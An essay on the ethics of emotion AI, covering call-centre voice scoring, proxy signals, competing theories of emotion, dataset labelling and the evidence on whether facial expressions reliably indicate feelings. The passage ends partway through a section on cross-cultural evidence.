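# The ethics of emotion AI: personal, interpersonal and societal risks of systems that read or simulate human emotion

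## What emotion AI is and how it works

Emotion AI, which engineers also call affective computing or emotional AI, refers to computer systems that infer people's emotions from data or behave as if they had emotions themselves. Examples include a program that scores a telephone voice for anger and a voice assistant that speaks more gently when the user sounds sad.

Nobody can measure an emotion directly, so these systems rely on proxy data such as facial movements, vocal pitch, heart rate or word choice. Some of the ethical worries about emotion AI arise because these proxies may mislead, but others would remain even if the proxies worked perfectly, and a few would get worse.

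### Emotion, mood and expression

Researchers have never agreed on what an emotion is, which is a problem for anyone building a system to detect one. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) starts from the definitions in a popular psychology textbook, which are good enough for most purposes. They describe an emotion as an immediate positive or negative response to an event or a thought. It has a bodily part (the heart speeds up), a behavioural part (the person runs or frowns) and a conscious part (the feeling). A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and has no trigger that the person can identify.

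Many researchers use "affect" as a general term for emotions, moods and related states. These states all have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant. They also differ in arousal, or how activated the person is. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but only excitement is high in arousal.

Other definitions exist. Rust points out that the American Psychological Association defines mood in two ways, as a short-lived state and as a disposition that may last for weeks. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* proposes telling emotions from moods by asking what the state is about. A person is afraid of a loose tiger, or sad about England's performance at the World Cup, but a person in a low mood may not be able to say what it is about. A listener can't tell this from a flat voice on a recording either.

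The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear includes a judgement that the bear is dangerous, a racing heart, an unpleasant feeling, a characteristic facial expression (raised eyelids, dropped jaw), an urge to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which of these are essential. A camera can record the face and a wristband the heart rate, but the judgement and the feeling can't be recorded directly, and these are usually what people want to know about when they ask how someone feels. The outward part of an emotion is called emotional expression, which includes any sign, deliberate or not, by which a person may show the emotion to others.

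### Picard's proposal

The field takes its name from Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard's 1997 book of the same name changed the last part to "deliberately influences", which excludes software that affects emotions by accident, such as a frustrating word processor. *Affective Computing*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, credits the term to the book, though the report used it first. IEEE now describes the field as the study of systems that recognise, interpret, simulate and respond to human emotion.

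Picard took a risk in studying emotion, which was not a topic "anybody serious wanted to be associated with", as she recalled in Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014). Part of the case for studying it came from neurology. Patients with frontal-lobe damage that blunts their feelings can spend a very long time on decisions that other people make easily, so emotion seems to be part of reasoning. Emotion is also part of dealing with people, and Picard argued that computers would do this better if they could recognize it.

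The report's main example is a computer that teaches the piano. If the pupil is frustrated and making mistakes, the program slows down and offers encouragement. If the pupil is pleased, it sets harder exercises. Distress without mistakes is harder to interpret, because the pupil might be moved by a requiem or upset by a stuck key.

Picard carefully defined "recognising" an emotion as measuring bodily behaviour that corresponds with high probability to an underlying emotion, and added in the report that "no one can read your mind (yet)". Sellers can be less careful. In iOCO's *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a press release from a reseller of voice-analysis software, an executive offers call centres a way to "measure the emotional state of both the customer and the agent".

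### Reading emotion, simulating it, and doing both

Picard classified computers by whether they could perceive emotion and whether they could express it. Most computers in 1995 could do neither, though the Macintosh could express a little emotion through its smiling disk icon. A program that scores the emotion in voices and shows the result on a manager's screen perceives emotion but doesn't express it.

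The perceiving half of emotion AI is emotion recognition, in which a system uses signals to assign an emotional state to a person. On the expressing side, simulated empathy matters most for ethics. This is output that presents a system as understanding or sharing a person's feelings, whether or not it does. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers build chatbots, avatars and robots to convey emotion through tone of voice, facial animation, gesture and phrasing, although the machines do not experience emotions in the human sense. Picard had earlier bet, in a footnote, that computers would one day be better than humans at feigning emotion.

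Many newer systems both read and simulate emotion. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) presents a social robot that tracks the emotion in a speaker's words and face during a conversation and continually updates a simulated emotional state for itself as listener. A language model uses the speaker's emotion and the robot's state to write a short reply, and the robot adds matching gestures and expressions. In a pilot study, users rated it above a text-only version for naturalness and empathetic listening, but these ratings don't measure whether it read their emotions correctly. A companion chatbot can read and simulate emotion without a camera by inferring the user's feelings from typed words and replying warmly.

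By 2026 such systems had spread well beyond the laboratory. In *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy dissertation, Prégent (2026) lists settings where organisations deploy emotion recognition, including retail, education, policing, border control, healthcare, human resources, self-tracking apps and robotics. The dissertation's abstract also mentions smart glasses. Border authorities are exploring systems that allegedly detect lies from micro-expressions, which are very brief movements of the face. Some employers are trying out software that tracks how positive their staff are. A list of sectors doesn't show how widely the systems are used, because a trial in one hospital counts the same as a contract covering every call at a bank. Leiden University's news item about the dissertation, *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), notes that the scientific validity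 of many of these systems remains contested.

### From a voice to a pay packet

An employer might use software to score a call-centre worker's voice for warmth and anger on every call, and base the size of the worker's bonus on the scores. The worker is the subject, the person whose emotion the software infers. The firm that built the software is the developer. The employer, who deploys it and acts on its output, is the operator.

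The worker is invented, but the conditions are close to real ones. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres in November 2025. They found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that rates speech or text as positive or negative. In interviews, union representatives said the resulting scores can move variable pay by up to 40 per cent, though that figure does not come from payroll records.

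It is also unclear how much of this is emotion recognition in the full sense. Managers and developers tell staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation, but many of the representatives suspect that tone counts too. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services uses AI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, and *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the firm rejects the charge that this is "oppressive and dystopian". Such a system would count as emotion AI only if some of the criteria concerned how people feel or how they come across emotionally.

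In the invented call centre, tone does count. The process begins with a signal, in this case the worker's voice on the line. Much besides emotion affects that signal, including the worker's accent, a head cold and the quality of the headset.

The software then extracts features, which are measurable properties of the speech. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) describes a shift away from features that engineers chose by hand, such as speech rate, fundamental frequency (heard as pitch) and intensity (heard as loudness). Newer systems use models that learn their own features from large amounts of speech, and those features capture the sound and the wording together. Developers have a reason to want both because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Empathy Omni*, the same sentence can mean different things depending on how a person says it. But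 combining them makes the managers' reassurance harder to check. The tone is lost if the software first transcribes the call, but if a newer model works from the audio, a manager may have no easy way to know whether tone affected the score.

Next the software needs labels, the emotion words it can assign. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that emotion systems learn from large collections of examples, many of them labelled by people, because nobody can write down rules that define anger in sound. The labels that developers treat as the correct answers are called the ground truth, though they are often decided by a vote among the people doing the labelling.

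*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses one such collection, Emozionalmente, which contains 6,902 clips from 431 speakers. Each clip expresses one of seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness or surprise. A group of 829 listeners then judged the clips, giving five judgements per clip. Each clip therefore has two candidate labels, the emotion the speaker meant to express and the emotion the listeners perceived, and a developer has to choose between them. Neither label records what the speaker felt. Warmth is not among the seven categories, so a developer who wants to score it has to decide what it sounds like and find people to label it.

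The output for a new call is a set of confidence scores. It might read: anger 0.62, neutral 0.30, sadness 0.08. One of the models in Picard's report shows how numbers of this sort can arise. It is a hidden Markov model with three states that nobody can observe, namely interest, joy and distress. The model contains a probability for each move from one state to another, and a probability for each observation (say, an inflection of the voice) given each state. For a possible run of states s₁, s₂, … and a series of observations o₁, o₂, …, it multiplies together, at every time step t,

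P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(oₜ | sₜ).

A standard algorithm then finds the sequence of states with the largest product, which is the one that best explains the observations. Later systems mostly use neural networks, but they often also output a probability for each category.

The score of 0.62 is, roughly, the model's estimate of the probability that a clip with these features would carry the label "anger" in the training data. It does not measure how angry the worker is. It is also the probability that the worker is angry only if the labels tracked real anger, the calls resemble the training clips, and the developer has checked that scores of 0.62 are right about 62 per cent of the time.

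The operator chooses the further rule that turns a score into a decision, and no fact about emotion determines its cut-offs. Suppose an employer flags any call that scores above 0.6 for anger and withholds the bonus after 15 flagged calls in a month. If the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of calls without anger, a worker who takes 400 calls that month and is never angry will collect about 20 flags, enough to lose the bonus.

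The last step is the effect on the person, in this case a worker who loses money and may not find out why. Pannini and Benassi heard of unexplained drops in performance scores after the software was introduced, and of staff who could not tell why they had lost points or how to fix the problem. Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others a review is hard to get. Picard suggested in 1995 that computers that read emotions should show people what they are reading. The tool iOCO sells has a display, but it shows the customer's emotions to the agent.

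The scoring also creates a feedback loop, because a worker who knows about it will start to speak in a way that suits the software. This month's scores therefore partly shape the speech that the software analyzes next month.

### From a sad voice to a consoling reply

The same steps can lead to a spoken reply instead of a pay decision. Dindar, Jiang and Shimizu (2026), in *Sympatheia*, built a voice assistant that infers affect from the user's speech and represents it as a position on two scales, valence and arousal. When the voice reveals little emotion, other sources, such as facial or bodily signals, can supply the position. The assistant uses it to shape the wording and delivery of its reply. If a user says "I'm fine" slowly and without expression, the assistant may rate them low on both scales and can reply as one would to a sad person.

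Developers specify how a consoling reply should sound and how it should be worded. *EchoMind* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, includes reference answers with descriptions of the target voice, such as "gentle and empathetic" in affect and "reassuring and patient" in tone. *ER-EDF* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to write one or two sentences, acknowledge feelings briefly and keep the conversation moving with one small next step. The reply may still comfort someone, but a user who was merely tired will also receive it in the same gentle voice.

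### Three levels of risk

Prégent argues that people use expressions to communicate, which helps them coordinate, negotiate and keep to shared norms, whereas an emotion recognition system treats an expression as data for diagnosing an inner state. If that is right, replacing a human listener with a system can affect more than the person it scores, so Prégent considers scenarios at the individual, interpersonal and societal levels.

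Personal harms affect the subject's own interests, such as money, privacy or peace of mind. Interpersonal harms damage relationships between particular people. Societal harms damage groups, institutions and shared practices. A single deployment can cause all three kinds of harm.

Emotion AI in a call centre can cause personal, interpersonal and societal harm. A worker who loses a bonus because the software classified a hoarse voice as angry suffers a personal harm. If the supervisor used to ask what had happened on a difficult call but now just looks up the score, trust between the two suffers, even if the score is correct. Societal harm requires the software to be used in more than one workplace. Many of the union representatives who spoke to Pannini and Benassi suggested that the software may be sensitive to accents. This is a suspicion rather than a measured result, but if it is true and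 most of an industry buys similar software, people with the affected accents will earn less across that industry.

A manager who overturns the score can give the worker the money back, but this does little to repair the worker's relationship with the supervisor. The pay gap also remains for everyone who did not appeal.

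## Proxy data: what stands in for an emotion

A developer whose system gives a score of 0.62 for anger has chosen a signal to record and, perhaps without noticing, an account of what anger is. In *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, Stark and Hoey (2019) sorted emotion-tracking systems by the signals they collect. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Stark and Hoey (2021) added theories of emotion and asked how combinations of theory and signal affect the systems that people build.

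### The signals

The 2019 paper covers images, sound, bodily signals and words. Royer (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, reports that the later version also includes behaviour over time. The last column below lists ordinary causes that have little to do with emotion but produce the same readings.

| Proxy | Examples | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the face and body | facial movement, gait, heat from the skin | bright light, a sore knee, a fever |
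| Voice | tone, cadence | a noisy room, speaking a second language |
| Physiological signals | skin conductivity, blood flow | stairs, coffee, hot weather |
| Behaviour over time | patterns of typing | a new job, a cracked screen |
| Words and symbols | written words, emoji | politeness, sarcasm, habit |

Words and emoji differ from the other proxies because people usually choose them. Someone who clicks the angry face under a Facebook post is communicating with other people, and Royer notes that systems that read such signals detect social displays and are not meant to infer an inner state. A problem arises if an advertiser later treats the click as a record of what the user felt.

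Royer also reports that computer scientists often use "affect" and "emotion" interchangeably. In much of psychology, affect is an immediate bodily response, while emotion is a more complex process that involves thought. A sweaty palm might therefore be decent evidence of affect but poor evidence of emotion.

### What the signals are supposed to show

The hiker's fear of the bear had several parts, from a judgement of danger to a racing heart. In *Gut Reactions*, the philosopher Prinz (2004) asks which part of such an episode is the emotion, and whether the emotion could still occur if any one part were missing. He calls this the problem of parts. Theories of emotion differ on the answer, and each answer makes some proxies look better than others.

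When the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked people from different walks of life to rank the components of emotion, nearly every group put feelings first. The exception was a group of philosophy students, who put thoughts first. In the 1880s, William James and Karl Lange argued that emotional feelings are feelings of the body. On their view, the heart races first, and our awareness of it racing is part of the emotion. They asked readers to imagine an emotion, subtract the bodily sensations, and see whether anything remained.

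If William James and Carl Lange were right that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body, a heart monitor records something close to the raw material of emotion. But the physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that fear and anger produce the same reactions in the internal organs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as still not fully settled. Antonio Damasio, who has a more recent version of the theory, thinks the brain can enter the state it would be in if the body had changed, even when the body hasn't, and a wristband would miss an emotion produced that way.

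Evaluative theorists think an emotion depends on how the person interprets the situation. For the philosopher Robert Solomon, anger is an intense judgement that one has been wronged. Psychologists more often treat the evaluation, which they call an appraisal, as the cause of the emotion. Prinz sets out the psychologist Richard Lazarus's account, in which a person becomes angry when they judge that an event thwarts their goals, their self-esteem, social standing or identity is at stake, someone is to blame, and an attack is possible and would probably help. A wrist-worn sensor does not measure any of these evaluations.

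A well-known problem for evaluative theories is that a person can judge flying to be safe and still be terrified of it, so the evaluation probably isn't an ordinary belief. Prégent also points out that we assess beliefs as true or false but emotions as fitting or unfitting. No sensor detects whether an emotion is fitting, so a system could correctly detect a worker's anger but not that the customer deserved it.

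Basic emotion theory belongs to the motivational tradition, whose theorists identify emotions with states that prepare us to act. Silvan Tomkins proposed nine innate affects, and Paul Ekman, who took up Tomkins's ideas, argued that the evidence supported six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. In Ekman's view, each has an evolved programme that, when triggered, rapidly changes the person's face, voice, nervous system and readiness to act. Each basic emotion should therefore have a characteristic expression that people everywhere can recognise, although people may mask it to follow local rules about showing emotion.

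This theory appeals to developers who have a camera and need a short list of categories. Royer reports that most commercial emotion AI builds on it, despite its "shaky scientific grounding". Its critics include psychological constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, who think the brain has no anger programme that moves the face. On Barrett's account, a person becomes afraid by categorising an unpleasant, highly activated state using the concept of fear. If she is right, a classifier cannot detect the facial effects of a fear programme, because no such programme exists. Her critics reply that this account implies that infants and animals have no emotions and that adults cannot mislabel their own.

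Many theorists define emotion as a combination of several components. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists these hybrid theories alongside feeling, evaluative and motivational theories as the main current options. But hybrids face what Prinz calls the problem of plenty, which is to explain what unites the parts if all of them are essential. One answer is that they share a particular cause. Prinz borrows an analogy from the philosopher Robert Gordon, who compares emotions, on some theories, to sunburn. The sun is not part of the burn, but red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A photograph of a red face can't establish whether the sun or an insult caused the redness.

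The problem of plenty has a practical counterpart in systems with several sensors. Developers often add a microphone and a heart monitor to a camera, hoping to improve accuracy. When the face looks calm but the heart is racing, they need a rule for which signal counts for more. Setting those weights means taking a position on the problem of parts, and developers can't find out whether that position is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

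### One frown, three readings

Suppose a bank's customer joins a video call, frowns at the screen, types "You have charged me twice again" and interrupts the adviser. The bank now has data on the customer's facial expression, the typed message and the course of the conversation. What these data mean depends on the developer's theory of emotion.

A developer who relies on basic emotion theory can start with the face. Under this theory, a customer's frown is an effect of an anger programme, and the software infers the cause from the frown. It can do this without the customer's typed complaint. The output is an emotion category and a number, with no information about what the customer is angry about. If the customer was squinting at small print, the output is wrong.

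Systems based on an evaluative theory of emotion rely mainly on text as proxy data. One such theory, the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory, has interested computer scientists. It holds that emotions arise when the mind compares new information with what the person already believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a voter who expects a favourite candidate to lose. News that the candidate won surprises the voter because it contradicts what they believed, and pleases them because it satisfies what they wanted. The same news would disappoint a voter who wanted the other candidate, so software that counts "won" as a positive word would misread that voter's reaction.

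The word "again" may be the most important in the customer's message, because it suggests that the customer half expected the second charge and so is displeased but not surprised. On this reading, the frown adds little. A frowning customer isn't angry unless a desire has been thwarted, and a customer with a still face could be furious. But the text is also a proxy, since people exaggerate when they want a refund.

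An evaluative reading also identifies the object of the emotion, such as the bank and the charge that a customer is displeased about. This information is useful to a complaints department, but also to a government that wants to know who is angry with it. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists possible benefits to public health and commerce, and includes the suppression of dissidents among the harms such systems could enable.

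Bayesian Affect Control Theory, or BayesACT, starts from the interaction. It extends the sociologist David Heise's affect control theory, on which people in a culture share rough sentiments about social roles and actions. They rate these on three scales: how good or bad, how powerful or weak, and how lively or quiet they are. An event has an actor, a behaviour and a person on the receiving end, so there are nine ratings in all, each from −4.3 to 4.3. Write f₁ to f₉ for the usual ratings, and τ₁ to τ₉ for the impressions that a particular event creates. The mismatch between them, called deflection, is

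D = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²,

where the weights wᵢ set how much each rating counts. Say that people normally rate a bank adviser at 1.5 for goodness, but this adviser mocks the customer and the rating falls to −1.0. With a weight of 1, that rating alone adds 2.5² = 6.25 to the deflection. An apology would bring it down again.

The central prediction is that, by default, people act to keep such impressions consistent with their usual sentiments. Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013) built this prediction into software in *Affect Control Processes*. The Bayesian part allows for uncertainty. The software can't observe whether the customer is acting as a valued client or as a victim of the bank, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, revises the probabilities as the conversation goes on, and uses them to choose what to do next.

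On this reading, the frown and the interruption are evidence of how the customer sees the two roles. An output of "anger" would be incomplete without the relationship that explains it. The model relies on sentiments that most people in a culture share, so it may poorly fit a customer from another culture or one with an unusual view of banks.

### How a label becomes the truth

Whichever theory a developer prefers, the software needs labelled examples. These may come from actors who pose or speak an emotion on request, from people who label other people's expressions, or from the subjects' own reports of what they feel, and each method measures something different.

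In *Labels and Emotions*, Campolo traces how the posed face became a standard example in machine learning. For a study published in 1969, Ekman and two colleagues started with about 3,000 photographs of posed expressions and looked for those showing "only the pure display of a single affect". They then asked people in several countries to match each chosen photograph to one of six emotion words. The researchers had removed the mixed and ambiguous faces before participants judged any, and participants could not answer that a face showed no particular emotion.

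*The emptiness at the heart of emotion recognition*, a newsletter essay, objects that nobody in the photographs was feeling the emotion viewers saw. The speakers in the Emozionalmente voice clips were not feeling the intended emotions either.

Ekman and Wallace Friesen later developed a more careful system, the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks facial movement down into 44 small units. Ekman estimated in 1992 that a coder needed roughly 100 hours of training, and then about an hour to measure one minute of expression. That year's report came out of a meeting between emotion researchers and computer scientists, who hoped that neural networks could take over the work and complained that they had no large database of labelled faces. Campolo argues that the two fields fitted together so easily because the psychologists' experiment already had the form of a machine-learning task, taking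 a picture of a face and returning a word from a list.

Researchers have built some databases that include spontaneous expressions, which partly answers the objection to using actors. But someone still has to label those expressions. If the developer hires annotators, they label what they see, usually without knowing the person or what happened just before. Annotators may also disagree, and a majority vote hides the disagreement.

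The remaining option is to ask the subject. A phone can prompt someone several times a day to rate how they feel, which is closer to the feeling than a stranger's guess. But people forget, lack the right word, or don't want their employer to know. How much these problems matter again depends on the theory of emotion. If emotions are conscious feelings, an honest and careful report is about the best evidence available. Damasio allows for emotions that the person is not aware of, which a report would miss. In Barrett's view, finding the word may be part of what makes the state that kind of emotion.

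Over time, people overlook these differences. One research group publishes a labelled dataset, and other groups train models on it and report how often their models reproduce the labels on examples held back from training. A company can then quote that figure as accuracy at recognising emotion. But if the labels came from actors, a score of 95 per cent means the software is good at telling which expression an actor was aiming for.

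When a model predicts its labels well, the labels can also seem more valid than they are. Campolo describes a habit in machine learning of treating a model's ability to find a pattern as evidence that the pattern reflects something real behind the data. Sometimes it does, but actors share conventions for looking angry, and a model could learn those conventions perfectly without learning anything about anger. This is why Stark and Hoey say we should not take computer scientists "at their word" when they treat their models of emotion as a source of ground truth.

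### From description to prescription

Stark and Hoey have a further worry, which is that people will start to live up to the measure. Their argument can be laid out like this:

1. Data on emotional expression reflect people's emotions imperfectly, and capture only part of them.
2. Developers and operators nonetheless present models built from these data as objective descriptions of how people feel.
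3. Someone with power over the subjects acts on the results.
4. The subjects adjust their attitudes to conform to the measure.
5. So a model offered as a description becomes a standard for how to feel, and the standard is a poor one.

In 2019 Stark and Hoey wrote that such models force people to adjust to a measure that is "partial, artificial, and potentially detached from lived experience". They left the third step implicit, but I don't see how "force" could be right without it.

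People have a reason to change their facial expressions when an employer ties a bonus to how warm they seem, but not when a cinema chain films them to compare two trailers.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. A worker who brightens their voice for the software has changed their expression but may feel the same as before. Stark and Hoey make the stronger claim that people adjust their attitudes, but they support it with argument rather than measurements. Royer says more cautiously that individuals may, over time, modulate their emotional responses to fit the system's norms. It is much easier to believe that people change their expressions, and that is enough for the model to work as a rule about how to behave.

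Real Life's *More Than a Feeling*, a magazine essay, argues that emotion detection doesn't work but will be used to try to change people's behaviour anyway. The second claim depends less on the first than it seems to, because a perfectly accurate detector could also change behaviour if it came with the same rewards and penalties. The pressure to conform comes from what the operator does with the score, while inaccuracy explains why the resulting standard is bad.

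Managers were telling staff to smile long before software could check whether they did. A worker who hears "smile more" knows that it is a demand and can argue with it. A score of 0.2 for warmth also reflects a demand, through the developer's choice of labels and the employer's choice of cut-off, but that demand is harder to see and dispute because the score looks like a finding about the worker.

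BayesACT has an openly prescriptive use. Royer describes it as predicting which emotions are appropriate in a situation and helping to guide users towards socially normative behaviour, for example in assistive technology for people with dementia. A prompt that helps a confused person through a conversation may be very welcome, but it matters whose norms the prompt is based on. Stark and Hoey worry that the values of technology firms will displace those of users and citizens. Their criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Hoey helped to develop BayesACT.

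### When a proxy is good enough

Defenders of emotion AI can point out that all psychological measurement uses proxies. Psychologists infer intelligence, pain and depression from test answers, ratings and behaviour, and few people think they should stop. TAWNY's *Understanding Emotion Analytics*, the documentation for a commercial product, concedes that a smile is only a proxy and that a smiling person may not be happy, but maintains that expressions carry a lot of information when read in context.

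I think this reply succeeds against anyone who objects to proxies as such.

How good a proxy is depends on its validity, the degree to which it captures what it is said to measure. A measure can be consistent without being valid. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy are consistent, and annotators who all mistake concentration for anger will agree with one another.

To use a proxy acceptably, a developer must first define what it is meant to show. "This person smiled", "observers would call this person happy" and "this person feels happy" need different evidence, so showing that a system detects smiles doesn't show that it detects felt happiness. The signal must also vary much more with the emotion than with accents, headsets or the weather. Someone has to check this against evidence other than the labels used to train the system. For a claim about feelings, that evidence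 might be careful self-reports together with knowledge of what had just happened to the person.

The check should also involve the kind of people the operator will use the system on, in the same kind of setting. A voice model that does well on actors in a studio may do badly on tired staff with cheap headsets. The error rate also has to be low enough for the decision at hand. TAWNY's smile measure might be good enough to compare the average response to two advertisements, provided that its mistakes don't favour one of them, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a particular viewer was unhappy.

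Depression questionnaires can be a more defensible proxy. People report their own symptoms, and a clinician can discuss a worrying score with them before deciding anything. But a questionnaire that works well in a clinic may fail in a job interview, where applicants have good reason to hide their symptoms. The call-centre score has the same problem. Once workers speak to suit the software, their voices may no longer indicate their feelings, even if they did before the bonus scheme.

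## Whether outward signs show what a person feels

Software that reads a scowl as anger makes the same inference people make every day. The inference assumes that angry people reliably scowl, that people who aren't angry rarely do, and that both hold across different people and situations. A scowl is good evidence of anger if all three assumptions are true. If any of them is false, it may still be evidence, but weaker than the software's output suggests.

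The best-known test of this inference for faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory predicts that expressions will vary a lot, but the review doesn't assume that theory. Some of the reviewers had relied on the inference in earlier experiments, in which they showed people photographs of posed scowls and gasps and treated these as the expressions of anger and fear.

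### From the face to the feeling

Most experiments on expression measure how often people smile when they are happy. An emotion-reading app needs the probability that someone is happy given that they are smiling, which can be very different. For example, nearly everyone with a broken leg limps, but most people who limp don't have a broken leg.

Bayes's theorem connects the two. For an emotion E and a sign S,

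P(E | S) = P(S | E) P(E) / [P(S | E) P(E) + P(S | not E) P(not E)].

Here P(S | E) is how often people feeling that emotion show the sign, which Barrett and colleagues call reliability. P(S | not E) is how often everyone else shows it, and a sign is specific to an emotion when this number is low. P(E) is the base rate, or how common the emotion is where the software runs. Researchers can estimate reliability and specificity in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on the setting, such as a call centre or classroom.

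The review's two other criteria are that results generalise to other people and settings, and that independent evidence shows participants really were experiencing the emotion. Researchers almost never meet the second, because no objective measure identifies anger. They rely instead on their own judgement of what should make people angry, on observers' judgements, or on what participants say they feel. A reported match between faces and emotions is therefore a match between faces and one of these substitutes.

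### Do angry people scowl?

To grade the evidence, Barrett and colleagues adapted cut-offs from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. A rate of 70 to 90 per cent counts as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. A correlation between about 0.20 and 0.39 also counts as weak.

The review draws on a 2018 meta-analysis that pooled 131 effect sizes from 76 studies, with 4,487 participants. During an emotional event, people made the predicted facial expression 22 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent for individual emotions. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they usually express anger in other ways.

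*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, separated studies that looked for the full expression from those that also accepted part of it. On a scale where 1 would mean that the expression always accompanies the emotion, the average was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial ones counted too. Software that requires the full anger expression will therefore miss most angry people. Accepting a lowered brow as enough will catch more of them, but it will also flag people who lower their brows for other reasons, such as trying to read small print.

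Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence on how people move their faces separately for several groups.

| Who moved their faces, and how | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in industrialised countries, spontaneously | weak | unknown |
| Adults in industrialised countries, posing | weak to strong | unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, spontaneously | unknown | unknown |
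| Adults in small, remote societies, posing | weak to strong | unknown |
| Babies and toddlers | unsupported | unsupported |
| People blind from birth | unsupported to weak | unsupported |

People produce the textbook expressions much better when asked to pose than when they react spontaneously. This is a problem for developers who train systems on posed faces, because a posed angry face shows what people believe anger looks like, which may not be how they look when they are angry.

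The faces of babies, who can't yet mask anything on purpose, don't reliably match the predictions of basic emotion theory either. This is a useful test because defenders of the theory can attribute the low rates for adults to masking. In a 1983 experiment, babies scowled when an adult gave them a cookie and then took it away, and the experimenters concluded that the babies were angry. The same research group later decided that these facial movements went with distress in general. Masking could still explain the results for adults, but even if it were true, it wouldn't help the operator of a camera, because a camera can't record a scowl that someone has suppressed.

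Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, interpret the 2021 numbers in the opposite way. They point out that the association is 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. They also argue that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included more studies in their main analyses, such as those comparing the same person across different emotions and those measuring amusement.

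Much of this disagreement is about what the correlation is used for. A correlation of 0.30 is impressive as evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but it is too weak a basis for judging one employee. It means that the intensity of the expression accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in reported emotion. Suppose that half the people in a room are angry, half are scowling, and the correlation between the two is 0.30. An observer who judged anger by the scowls would be right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

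The point about excluded studies is harder to dismiss. If expressions match feelings more consistently within one person than across people, software that has learned a person's usual expressions might do better than software that scores strangers, as most cameras in shops and at borders do.

The word "weak" is also open to question. It depends on Haidt and Keltner's cut-offs, which were for studies in which people label faces. Barrett and colleagues presumed that they would also suit studies of how people move their faces. A critic could reject the cut-offs, and the word with them, but the 22 per cent figure would still stand. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review of posed and spontaneous expressions that cites both camps, describes general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, and that the relationship is weak and variable.

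### What else a scowl can mean

Much less is known about specificity. Most studies don't report how often people make the predicted expression when they are not feeling the predicted emotion. Without that rate, researchers usually can't use Bayes's theorem to calculate how likely a person making the expression is to feel the emotion.

The smile is the best-studied case. A Duchenne smile lifts the mouth, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and psychologists have long considered it the sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did. Other research shows that people can produce Duchenne smiles deliberately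 when they aren't happy.

Even professional actors don't show emotion in a standard way. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated the scenarios for 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only three of these, fear, happiness and surprise, with moderate reliability and specificity. Anger, which call centres care about most, was not one of the three. When other participants rated the photographs, their ratings depended on whether they had also read the scenario. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* gives the well-known example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Viewers see triumph in the whole photograph but not in her face alone.

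Barrett and colleagues looked at meta-analyses of heart, breathing and skin measurements and found no reliable bodily pattern for any emotion category, even though few people can control signals such as sweat. During anger, the skin's conductivity may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotional episodes. Individual experiments often find patterns that separate one emotion from another, but these patterns tend to differ from one experiment to the next, even with the same methods and similar participants. Barrett and colleagues allow that better sensors may one day explain this variation.

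### Do the signs travel?

Much of the classic evidence that expressions are universal comes from tasks like Ekman's, in which people match faces to a short list of emotion words. The list raises agreement, because people readily describe scowling faces as puzzled or determined when researchers offer stories about those states. In some early fieldwork in the South Pacific, participants volunteered other answers, such as "she is just looking", and the researchers then asked them for an emotion word.

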